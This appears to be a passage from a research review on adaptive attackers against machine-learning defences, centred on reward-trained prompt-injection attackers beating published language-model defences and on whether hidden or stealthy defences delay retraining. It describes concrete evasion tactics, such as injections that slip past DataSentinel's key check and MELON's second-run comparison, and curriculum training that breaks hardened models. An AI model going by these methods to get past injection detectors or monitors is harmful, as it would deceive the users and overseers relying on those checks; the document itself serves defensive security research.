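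A perfect player can be the wrong opponent for testing a victim. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) studied a game with about four trillion states, in which a solver can calculate the best move. When the solver is losing, it only prolongs the game. A trained exploiter would try to steer the victim into unfamiliar positions, where the victim might make a mistake and fail to win. The researchers therefore built an opponent to exploit the victim's errors.

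The attacker's training settings need similar attention. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defences and tested them against 432 attackers, each with different settings. These attackers alter what the victim observes instead of playing against it. The strongest 5% of attackers against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. A tester who retrains an attacker using settings that worked on an earlier defence may therefore underestimate the attacker.

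Researchers now use exploiters during training as well as afterwards. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, for example, trains attacker and defender language models together. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) does something similar for a victim that keeps learning while it plays. In each of six rounds, the researchers froze the victim's learning rule but let its behaviour change, and trained an exploiter that could see the victim's current strategy before choosing its own. They then trained the rule against a mixture of opponents that included these exploiters.

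Cooperative games need a different kind of attacker. If both players share a reward, an attacker can ruin the victim's score by refusing to do its part, which reveals nothing about the victim. In one experiment from *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), ordinary adversarial policies learned to collect no coins, and every victim scored zero. Attackers required to behave rationally found real weaknesses in the victims, and training against them made the victims more robust.

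## Do defences of language models hold when the attacker is trained against them?

Attacks on language models take two main forms. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden, such as explaining how to build a weapon. In prompt injection, described earlier, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are language models that can send emails, run programs or buy things.

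Both attacks consist of text, so another language model can write them. The attacker can train that model against the defended one, much as Tseng and colleagues trained Go programs against a frozen copy of KataGo.

### How reward trains an attacker

In each round of training, the attacking model proposes an injection, and the tester places it in material that the defended model will read. The tester then runs the defended model and scores what it does. A training algorithm updates the attacking model's weights so that high-scoring injections become more likely. The attacker needs to see only the defended model's behaviour, not its weights.

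Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, write this as an optimisation problem. Let z be a test case, made up of the user's task, the material the model will read and the attacker's goal. The reward r(z,p) is 1 if injection p makes the defended model carry out that goal, and 0 otherwise. If φ stands for the attacking model's weights, training tries to

maximise over φ the average of r(z,p),

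where the attacker with weights φ writes p after seeing z. This average is the attack success rate, so training is a search for the best response to a fixed defence.

A common algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same test case. It draws K injections, works out the average r̄ and standard deviation σ of their rewards, and gives each attempt an "advantage" of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the mean reward r̄ is 0.1 and the standard deviation σ is 0.3, so the success has an advantage of 3 and each failure has an advantage of −1/3.

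Nasr and colleagues gave their attacking model the methods section of each defence's paper. In each session, the attacker made five attempts at one test case, and saw the response and a score after each attempt. It had 32 sessions per case, and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO updated its weights by comparing those sessions. The scores were finer than pass or fail, which helps training but can also reward the wrong behaviour. Against one defence, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, because the score measured how likely the defended model was to produce that phrase. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

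### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. The methods were gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning, automated search, and a competition for human attackers. Only four of the 12 defences faced an attacker whose weights changed. The other eight faced search and human attackers.

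Three of the defences work by changing the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1%, but a search-based attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. RPO adds text optimised to block known jailbreaks. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning got past it 98% of the time, and a gradient-based attack did so 96% of the time.

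Another three defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. The reward-trained attacker succeeded every time against two of them, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The third, Meta-SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated emails, bank accounts and travel bookings. Search raised the success rate to 96%.

Four more are filters, separate models that inspect text and flag suspected injections. The remaining two depend on information hidden from the attacker, which the next section covers. The table shows how the prompting defences and filters performed on 80 AgentDojo cases when protecting two different models. The fixed attack is a standard template, and the search could query the defended system up to 800 times per case.

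| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
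| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never works on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a test that used only this attack would give the model a perfect score with or without a defence. When the attacker uses search, some defences do help this model, though none reduces the attack's success rate below 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

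PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

Most of these defences would have failed even if the attacker hadn't retrained. A language model can use feedback on a failed attempt to write a better one without changing its weights, which a face recogniser or a traffic classifier cannot do. The search often needed few attempts, and its successes against Gemini in the table took a median of 13 to 46 queries. Retraining mainly lets the attacker reuse what it has learned to write an injection for a new test case immediately, whereas a search starts again for each case.

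People were still the better attackers in that study. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one human competitor succeeded in each. The human result pools the efforts of many people; the best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found a similar contrast in January 2025. Its tests, reported in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, used AgentDojo and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to injection. The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. In a red-teaming exercise, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then tested the agent with new attacks, which they developed for this model without training an attacking model. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that had not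 been used to develop it, and the new attacks also worked in three simulated environments they were not designed for. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five attacker goals, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

The pattern has continued with newer agents. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested web agents that use screenshots. A language model revised a deceptive pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence. Across 21 combinations of defence and agent type, the agent completed the attacker's goal about 92% of the time on average. Here too, the attacker's weights stayed the same.

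### When there is no reward to learn from

GRPO can learn from a test case only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If all K attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, work out how often a case is informative. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of getting at least one success and at least one failure is

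1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65% when s is 10%, but about 1% when s is 0.1%. When s is zero, the attacker learns nothing, however long it practises.

Training an attacker is difficult when successes are rare, even if there are some. The attacker may settle on the first few injections that worked and stop trying others, or the many failures may outweigh what it could learn from the successes. PISmith, the training method in the paper of that name, counters this by encouraging variety and giving successes more weight while they are rare. On one benchmark with GPT-5 nano as the target, a PISmith attacker succeeded on 95% of single attempts, compared with 11% for an attacker trained with standard GRPO. Testing with only the GRPO attacker would have made GPT-5 nano seem far more resistant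 than it was.

Even PISmith failed against two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker directly against each model and gave it ten tries at each of 560 test cases, but no try succeeded. A second method, which trains against an undefended model and the target together, also never succeeded.

Yin and colleagues then trained the attacker, a small open model with four billion parameters, on easier targets before harder ones. They kept the learning algorithm and training tasks the same throughout. The table shows success within ten tries.

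| Training before the final target | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Poorly matched easier targets | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Well-matched easier targets | 87.5% | 45.0% |

Each easier target has to be hard enough to prepare the attacker for the next one. An attacker that has mastered a very weak model may still fail every time against a strong one, in which case the earlier training has not helped. Training on Terra, the more robust of the two models, also raised the attack's success rate against Luna from 87.5% to 93.8%. On single attempts, the final attacker succeeded 69.6% of the time against Luna and 18.3% against Terra.

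The attacker had trained on one of the benchmark's three subject areas, which may inflate these figures somewhat, but it also did well in the other two. On AgentDojo, which it had not trained on, it succeeded against Terra in 29.9% of cases within ten tries, while an untrained copy of the attacker scored zero.

Direct retraining would have badly misled a defender here, because the oblivious attacker and the retrained one both scored zero. The measured retraining gap was therefore zero, even though a small attacker could learn to beat both models. The usual check on a training procedure, trying it on a defence already known to be broken, would not have revealed the problem, because PISmith works well on weaker models. Starting from an earlier adversary only reduced the training needed for the next attack in Go, but here the attacker could not learn at all without it.

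### Attackers trained on other models

Yin and colleagues then tested the attacker they had trained against Terra on six models it had not been trained against. Its success rate within ten tries ranged from 21.8% on Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95.4% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and was 47.3% on the newer GPT-6 Luna. Before training, the attacking model had scored zero on five of the six and 0.2% on the other.

One of these experiments also measured the gain from retraining. Against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the attacker from Terra succeeded in 35.5% of cases. After further training on Muse Spark 1.2, it succeeded in 82.3%, so the retraining gap was at least 46.8 points. Meta then released version 1.3, which it described as more resistant to prompt injection. The attacker trained on version 1.2 still succeeded against it in 73.9% of cases without further training.

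Given these results, limiting access to a model gives a defender only partial protection. A company can make direct retraining harder by restricting how often outsiders query its model, or by banning accounts that appear to be practising attacks. But an attacker can still train on other companies' models, or on open models that nobody can restrict, and then attack the real target. In the notation used earlier, the maximum of U(a,d) has to include attackers whose training never involved d, as well as those retrained directly against it.

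CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 models and succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones too, but not the other way round. This fits the failure of attackers trained only on very weak models, and it gives the most robust model some protection. That protection shrinks as other models catch up, because attackers then have better targets to practise on.

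The sharpest contrast is between two attacks on a model trained specifically to resist adaptive attackers. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that an attacker trained with PISmith succeeded in only 9.0% of cases against its defended version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded against the defended Qwen model in 87.1% of cases, although it had never trained against this defence. The two tests used different benchmarks, so the difference doesn't come entirely from where the attackers trained. But the tests of SecPO below show that the defence also failed against another attack on a single benchmark.

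### Defenders who train against an attacker

OpenAI uses a reward-trained attacker to improve the defences of ChatGPT Atlas, the browser agent mentioned in the first section. When the attacker finds a new kind of injection that works, OpenAI trains the agent on it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. By December 2025 it had released one such update to all Atlas users. The same process can include attacks that outsiders are already using. OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the update, and it did not report training a fresh attacker against the updated agent. Further training of the existing attacker would test the update, but only OpenAI would see the result. The company says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

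OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained alongside a varied group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for making the defenders fail, and the defenders for resisting while still completing their tasks. This took as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. The resulting attacker could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5. It found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human attackers. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people outperformed automated search, though in different scenarios and with a different attacker.

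After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection benchmark, the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. (OpenAI reports direct injections separately from indirect ones, such as those planted in web pages.) Sol also failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on Sol. OpenAI says that the model's ordinary abilities did not decline.

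These are large improvements against the attacks OpenAI measured, but the 0.05% is not the success rate of a retrained attacker. GPT-Red can revise an attack after seeing a response, but its weights were fixed before GPT-5.6 trained on its output. The KataGo results show that a defender can learn to beat an old attacker every time and still lose often to a fine-tuned version of it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as a way both to evaluate OpenAI's systems and to make them more robust. Once an attacker has been used to train a model, its success rate against that model is a poor guide to what a new attacker could do. OpenAI's announcement does not report any new attacker trained against Sol.

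Yin and colleagues' attacks on GPT-5.6 show that the family isn't immune to trained attackers, but they don't fill this gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol, Terra and Luna as three separate models, and Yin and colleagues tested only the two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. Their injections were also indirect. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how often a trained attacker would beat Sol.

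Several 2026 projects outside OpenAI also train attacker and defender together. If the attacker never wins, it gets no reward and stops improving, and the defender then has nothing new to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker first so that the defender doesn't dominate. *CoER* (2026) starts the attacker on examples of successful attacks written by other models. It then trains each side against past opponents as well as current ones, which should make the defender less likely to forget old attacks as it learns new ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also starts the attacker on examples, and trains the defender in a second stage.

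In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) considered training the attacker too expensive for almost anyone but the largest companies, so they used an attacker that searches for attacks but keeps its weights fixed. For each training example, it makes 240 attempts to divert the current version of the model, and the model then trains on the best attempt.

They also changed what the model learns from these attacks. Meta-SecAlign penalises the model for moving too far from the undefended model's behaviour, in order to keep it useful. But on an input that contains an injection, the undefended model behaves badly, so the penalty pulls the defended model back towards the behaviour it should be losing. Chen and colleagues use the undefended model's response to the clean input as the reference. In symbols, the ideal defended model satisfies

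π(y | input with injection) = π₀(y | same input without injection),

where π₀ is the undefended model and y is any response. The defender inserted the injection in the first place, so it has the clean input and can calculate the right-hand side.

Chen and colleagues then used PISmith to train a separate attacker against each finished model, a step the OpenAI reports leave out. The table shows their results for versions of Qwen3.6-27B on a single benchmark, along with results for a search attack modelled on that of Nasr and colleagues. The model in the third row was trained with Meta-SecAlign's objective but with the stronger training attacks.

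| Defence | Freshly trained attacker, 10 tries | Search, up to 800 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign with stronger attacks | 6.5% | 60.9% |
| SecOPD | 9.0% | 86.7% |
| SecPO | 1.8% | 13.3% |

SecPO did best in both tests, with no noticeable loss of ability on ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, the search succeeded against SecPO in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Successful attacks also cost more, averaging $34.90 each instead of $5.92. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, went through the full training with live attacks, and a freshly trained attacker beat it in 7.0% of cases. The Qwen model trained only on attacks saved from the Llama run, so transfer between models can help defenders as well as attackers.

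The first column can overstate how robust a defence is. Against the freshly trained attacker, SecOPD and the strengthened Meta-SecAlign (the middle rows) look nearly as robust as SecPO, yet search broke them most of the time. Search had many more tries, which accounts for some of the difference. But each trained attacker also started from an ordinary small model and trained directly against the hardened target, and Yin and colleagues saw learning stall under those conditions. The 1.8% for SecPO may therefore be too low, and the 13.3% from search is the safer figure. An attacker first trained on easier models would test SecPO more rigorously than either the freshly trained attacker or search.

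To withstand a retrained attacker, a defence like SecPO would need its equation to hold for every possible injection. The model would then respond to each injection exactly as it does to the clean input, so all attackers would have the same success rate and training one would be pointless. The flipped bit at q = 0.5 was safe for the same reason. But SecPO enforces the equation only on the injections seen in training, and a new attacker can look for others.

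Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, pursue the same goal through the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). They take pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an injection added, that end in the same few tokens. At those tokens, they train the model's activations to match those the undefended model produces for the clean prompt. The pairs are fixed in advance, so no attacker learns during training. For comparison, they also train models to reproduce the undefended model's written answers to the clean prompts.

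They then trained a new attacker against each finished model to make the model print a particular phrase. These attackers succeeded against the undefended models nearly every time. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, training on written answers did better against fixed attacks, which succeeded 4.4% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 29.6% for activation training. But the newly trained attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time against training on written answers and 37.0% against activation training. Activation training also did better against the new attackers on three of the other four models, though on one of these, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, neither method gave much protection. On the fourth, Phi-4-reasoning, training on written answers gave better protection but made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

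## What is a stealthy defence, and does stealth prevent retraining?

An attacker whose old model still seems to work has little reason to train a new one. A defender might therefore hide a defence, or at least how it works, and hope the attacker never retrains. Whether this succeeds depends on what the defender hides and what the attacker can still see.

### Definitions borrowed from attacks

Researchers mostly use "stealthy" to describe attacks. A stealthy attack on an image classifier changes a picture too little for people to notice, and one on a drone's navigation leaves the drone's sensor readings looking normal. The term "stealthy defence" seems to have no standard definition, although engineers who protect power grids have come close to one.

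In a false data injection attack, an attacker alters a power grid's sensor readings to mislead its operators about the grid's state. To get past the checks for bad data, the attacker has to know the electrical properties of the lines, which it can learn by watching the readings over time. A moving target defence changes those properties slightly so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) mentions a "hidden" version meant to be stealthy. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024) lists "hiddenness" as a design criterion alongside effectiveness and cost, where hiddenness means keeping the attacker from learning that the defence is active. A hidden version keeps the power flows as they were before the change, which often makes it less effective, and it can still become visible later as the flows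 shift.

Being hidden in this sense is only part of what a defender might mean by stealth. The table lists four meanings and gives a test for each.

| What the defender hides | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The change itself, by making it too small to notice | Show people altered and unaltered examples and see whether they can tell them apart |
| The statistical difference between defended and undefended data | Train a detector on both and compare its detection rate with its false-alarm rate |
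| The mechanism, or a secret key inside it | Run the attack with and without the secret and compare the success rates |
| The results of the attack | Count how many outcomes the attacker can observe, and how late |

Even attack researchers seldom test whether their changes are too small to notice. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reran 20 attacks on image classifiers, compared the pictures using 24 measures of similarity or quality, and collected more than 1,500 questionnaire responses. Most of the attacks made changes that people could see. A trained model may also easily detect a change that people miss, as with the altered photographs that a detector caught almost every time.

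Statistical stealth has exact definitions. *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) calls an attack ε-stealthy if no detector's detection rate ever exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than ε. To apply this to a defence, let P be the distribution of what the attacker observes without the defence, and Q the distribution with it. The best possible detector's advantage is the total variation distance,

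TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over every possible observation x. At zero, a detector can only guess. At one, it can always tell whether the defence is there.

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) instead uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which AttriGuard also uses in choosing its noise. An attack is strictly stealthy only if the divergence is zero. KL divergence adds up over independent observations, so a difference too small to detect in one observation becomes detectable after enough of them. A defence can also be detected from how observations relate to one another. For example, if a defender disguises web traffic with recordings from a small library, each visit looks genuine, but the same recordings keep recurring. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) averages detectability over possible runs,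 so an attack can count as stealthy even if it is easy to detect in a few of them.

These measures depend on what the attacker observes. In the flipped-bit example, the released signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the flip probability q, so the total variation distance is zero if the attacker sees only signals. If the attacker also learns the true bits, the distance is 0.8q, which reaches 0.8 when the defender flips every signal.

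### Why an effective defence reveals itself

*Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* gives the usual reason for hiding a defence. Attackers who detect it will become more careful, study its pattern and adapt. If they don't notice it, they have no reason to make that effort.

The trouble is that a defence is supposed to make the attacker fail more often, and an attacker who sees its own results can notice that. The success rate of the old attacker a0 is the probability of an event, namely that its guess is right. Total variation distance is the largest difference that the defence makes to the probability of any event. So if P and Q include the outcomes,

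U(a0, no defence) − U(a0,d) ≤ TV(P,Q).

A defence that cuts the old attacker's success rate from 90% to 50% changes the distribution of outcomes by a total variation distance of at least 0.4. An attacker who sees the outcomes can therefore detect the defence statistically.

Liu and colleagues, whose work on adversarial policies appeared in the section on games, prove a similar trade-off for an attacker who controls a player only part of the time. Less control makes the play look more normal but limits the damage the attacker can do.

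*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* illustrates the difference with a hidden pit and a hidden camera. An attacker who falls into the pit knows where it is and can tell others, while the camera can film an attacker without revealing anything. Defences that only record can therefore stay hidden longer than those that block, but they prevent nothing until somebody acts on what they record.

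### How quickly an attacker notices

Suppose an attacker is used to being right 90% of the time and suspects that a defence has reduced this to p. A sequential test lets the attacker check after every outcome. The attacker keeps a running total, adding ln(p/0.9) for each success and ln((1 − p)/0.1) for each failure, and concludes that there is a defence if the total reaches ln 99, about 4.6, or that there isn't if it falls to −4.6. Each kind of mistake then has a probability of about 1%.

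If p is 50%, each failure adds 1.61 and each success subtracts 0.59, so three failures in a row are enough. More generally, when the defence is there, the total rises by an average of

D = p ln(p/0.9) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.1)

per outcome. This is the KL divergence between the two success rates. The attacker needs about 4.5/D outcomes on average (not quite 4.6/D, because the test sometimes ends with the wrong answer).

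| Success rate under the defence | Outcomes needed to notice | Successes prevented by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 9 | 3.5 |
| 70% | about 29 | 6 |
| 80% | about 100 | 10 |
| 88% | about 2,100 | 43 |

The approximation slightly understates the numbers because the total usually overshoots 4.6 a little. The attacker also has to know its normal success rate. That rate can drift for reasons other than the defence, so an attacker could easily attribute a two-point fall to chance or a change in the data.

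The last column shows that a weak defence can prevent more successes in total before the attacker notices it. If the drop in success is halved, the attacker takes roughly four times as long to detect the defence, so the total prevented roughly doubles. But any one user gets little protection, because the attacker still guesses their private fact 88% of the time.

### Attackers who never see the outcome

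Some attackers never find out whether they were right. A data broker who guesses strangers' politics from the pages they like might sell the guesses without checking them. The broker would then lack the record of right and wrong guesses that the sequential test needs, and the defence could go unnoticed for years.

However, the broker can get outcomes itself by testing the classifier on people who have disclosed their politics, if some of them use the defence. It could also run the defence on accounts it controls. Even without outcomes, the broker may notice that the altered data looks odd. In the earlier example of Boston and Seattle users, a single score of +1 or −1 reveals that somebody is altering profiles.

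An attacker can also adapt to a defence without noticing it. Websites change, so an eavesdropper who identifies them from encrypted traffic has to collect new recordings from time to time. If the browser's developers have added a defence and the eavesdropper records through the current version, the new training data will include it. Similarly, *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* notes that attackers who fail to detect a change to the grid precisely could still infer it by monitoring the sensors and estimating the grid's configuration again. Stealth removes one reason to retrain, but it doesn't stop an attacker who retrains on a schedule.

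Whether an attacker can notice a defence also doesn't determine whether retraining would help. All four combinations are possible, even for an attacker that starts with no outcomes and gets labelled examples only when it retrains.

| | Retraining helps | Retraining doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Visible without outcomes | Moving half of the profiles to +1 or −1 | Replacing every signal with 0 |
| Invisible without outcomes | Flipping every signal | Flipping each signal with probability 1/2 |

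Only the defences on the left need stealth. A defender using one of those on the right can announce it.

### Hidden prompts in language-model defences

Two of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. DataSentinel looks for prompt injections by asking a separate language model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it, and DataSentinel flags the text. Its designers trained the detecting model against simulated adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none.

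Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against DataSentinel. The attacking model tried to make the protected model detect spam when the user had asked for the sentiment of a text, or the reverse. It got past the detector in every case, and the protected model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. One successful injection presented spam detection as the main task and sentiment as a clue to the answer, without mentioning the secret key. The attacker didn't need to find the key, because it could write text that diverted the protected model without disrupting the dummy task.

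MELON protects agents by running them twice. The first run is normal. In the second, MELON replaces the user's request with a request to summarise what the agent's tools returned, such as the contents of an email. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction to take it probably came from what the tools returned rather than from the user, so MELON flags it. The attacker isn't supposed to know about the summary request.

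A search attack with no knowledge of MELON succeeded against it 76% of the time, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the normal run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, success rose to 95%. The search soon produced injections that told the agent to ignore the malicious instructions if it was summarising a file. Keeping the mechanism secret therefore reduced the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still succeeded. The search kept the attacking model's weights fixed, so these figures don't show how well a retrained attacker would do.

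### Honeypots inside a classifier

A honeypot is a deliberate weakness that attracts attackers so that the defender can catch them. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), Shan, Wenger and colleagues built honeypots into image classifiers. They added a faint pattern to some of the training images and trained the classifier to give any image with that pattern a chosen label. They call this easy route to the label a trapdoor. An attacker looking for a small change that produces the label tends to find the trapdoor first.

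The defender records the classifier's average internal activations on images with the trapdoor pattern, and keeps this average secret as a signature. If a new image produces activations too similar to the signature, the defender flags it. Against attackers who didn't know about the defence, this caught at least 94% of adversarial images while flagging 5% of normal ones. The classifier's accuracy on normal images fell by at most about one percentage point.

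Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, defeated the basic version of the honeypot defence in two and a half hours. The attack changes the image step by step. Whenever the classifier labels the image correctly, the next step makes an error more likely without making the image more similar to the signature. Whenever the classifier is wrong, the next step reduces that similarity. The detector caught none of these attacks when set to flag 10% of normal images.

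That version of the attack used the signature, but Carlini found that an attacker who has the classifier can estimate the signature. The attacker makes ordinary adversarial images, which fall into the trapdoor, and averages the activations they produce. The better the trapdoor attracts attacks, the better this estimate should be. A honeypot therefore has much the same problem as a defence with visible outcomes, because the behaviour that makes it effective also reveals its secret.

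Shan and colleagues responded by checking a random 5% of the activations, a sample the defender can easily change at any time. On handwritten digits, this cut the success rate of the attack with access to the signature from nearly 90% to about 40%. They call the result preliminary, and Carlini didn't test the amended defence. An attacker might do better by planning for many random samples at once, as Athalye and colleagues did with randomly resized images. These attackers search for images instead of training a model, but a learned attacker could exploit the same leak. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) applies the trapdoor idea to text classifiers, using chosen words instead of a pattern of pixels.

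### Decoys that the attacker knows about

Secrecy matters less if a defence still works on attackers who know about it. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed an experiment with 123 professional red teamers, people whose job is to break into systems to test them. Each spent a day exploring a simulated company network of 50 real machines. For about half of them, the network also contained 50 decoys that responded to scans almost like real machines but that nobody could break into. The researchers also told about half of the participants that "there may be deception on the network", whether or not it was true.

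The combination of decoys and a warning changed the attackers' behaviour most, compared with having neither. Earlier research had disagreed about the effect of warning attackers. One survey had concluded that deception works much better when attackers don't know about it, while other researchers expected forewarned attackers to suspect traps everywhere.

The warning revealed that decoys might exist, but not which machines they were. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since the design was public and only the decoys' identities were secret. The result may not carry over to learned attackers. A warning can make a person hesitate, but it wouldn't slow down a classifier, and a model with enough practice on the network might learn that attacks on some machines never succeed. The experiment also doesn't show what the participants would have learned with more practice, because they had only one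 day.

### Hiding the results

A defender can try to hide outcomes from the attacker, as Facebook did with spammers and phishers. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes a cycle with four phases. An attack begins, Facebook detects it and prepares a response, the response works until the attacker notices, and the attacker then looks for a way round it. Facebook tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the other two.

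Facebook obscured its responses so that attackers would take longer to notice them. For example, someone using a suspected phishing account could still see the messages it had sent, but the intended victims couldn't. To lengthen the last phase, Facebook preferred to detect attacks by features that are hard to change, such as the network addresses they come from, rather than by the wording of messages. Stein and colleagues aimed to make attacks unprofitable, and did not expect any response to work for ever.

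Stein and colleagues don't report how much time the hidden responses gained. In *My first year fighting spam*, from the same year, a Facebook engineer says that attackers commonly reacted to new protections quickly, sometimes within hours. That covers protections in general, not only hidden ones. Even a few hours' delay can help against phishing, because attackers can use each stolen account to steal others. Stein and colleagues graph one attack whose volume grew for about eight hours before Facebook detected it.

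Facebook can't hide every outcome from attackers. A phisher's messages link to a page that the phisher controls, so the phisher can count the passwords that arrive. Suppose one message in a hundred normally produces a password. If Facebook silently blocks every message, the phisher can detect the block at the 1% significance level after about 460 messages without a password. A phisher who sends thousands of messages an hour will send that many within minutes, though victims take longer to respond.

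Delaying results and falsifying them have different effects. If an attacker sees r outcomes a day, needs n of them to notice a defence, and gets each one L days late, it notices after about

L + n/r

days. A delay adds a fixed wait, which matters most when the attack soon loses its value. False results increase n itself. In the case where success falls from 90% to 50%, an attacker who sees the wrong result 40% of the time sees an apparent fall from 58% to 50%. It now needs about 350 outcomes to notice, compared with 9 when the results are accurate. Query limits work by reducing r.

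OpenAI withholds a different kind of feedback from outsiders, namely the full reasoning of its ChatGPT Atlas browser agent. It says that access to this reasoning gives its own attacker an "asymmetric advantage" in finding injections first, but it hasn't published a measurement of the advantage. An outsider can still train an attacker on the agent's actions, as PISmith does with rewards that record only success or failure. Hiding the reasoning probably makes training slower and more expensive, but doesn't prevent it.

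### Replacing a key before the attacker learns it

A replaceable key helps only if the defender replaces it fast enough. Suppose the defender in the flipped-bit example, who tosses one coin to decide whether to flip every signal or none, now tosses again after every k signals. The attacker knows this design and learns the true bit after each guess. Within each run of k signals, the attacker's best strategy is to repeat or reverse the signal, depending on which has been right more often so far in that run.

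The first guess in each run is right half the time. After one labelled example, the attacker has the right rule 90% of the time, so its next guess is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. The table gives the average over the whole run.

| Signals per coin toss | Attacker's average success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 100 | 89% |

If the defender uses a new coin for each signal, the attacker never gets to use what it has learned, but using one coin for every ten signals loses most of that benefit. The protection depends on how many useful examples the attacker collects before the key changes, so changing it every minute can be too slow in one system, while every few hours can be fast enough in another.

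Power grids may be a favourable case for the defender. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* cites an analysis of how attackers learn from sensor readings, which suggests that changing the power lines' properties every few hours is enough to make what they have learned useless. More frequent changes are safer but cost more and can disrupt the grid.

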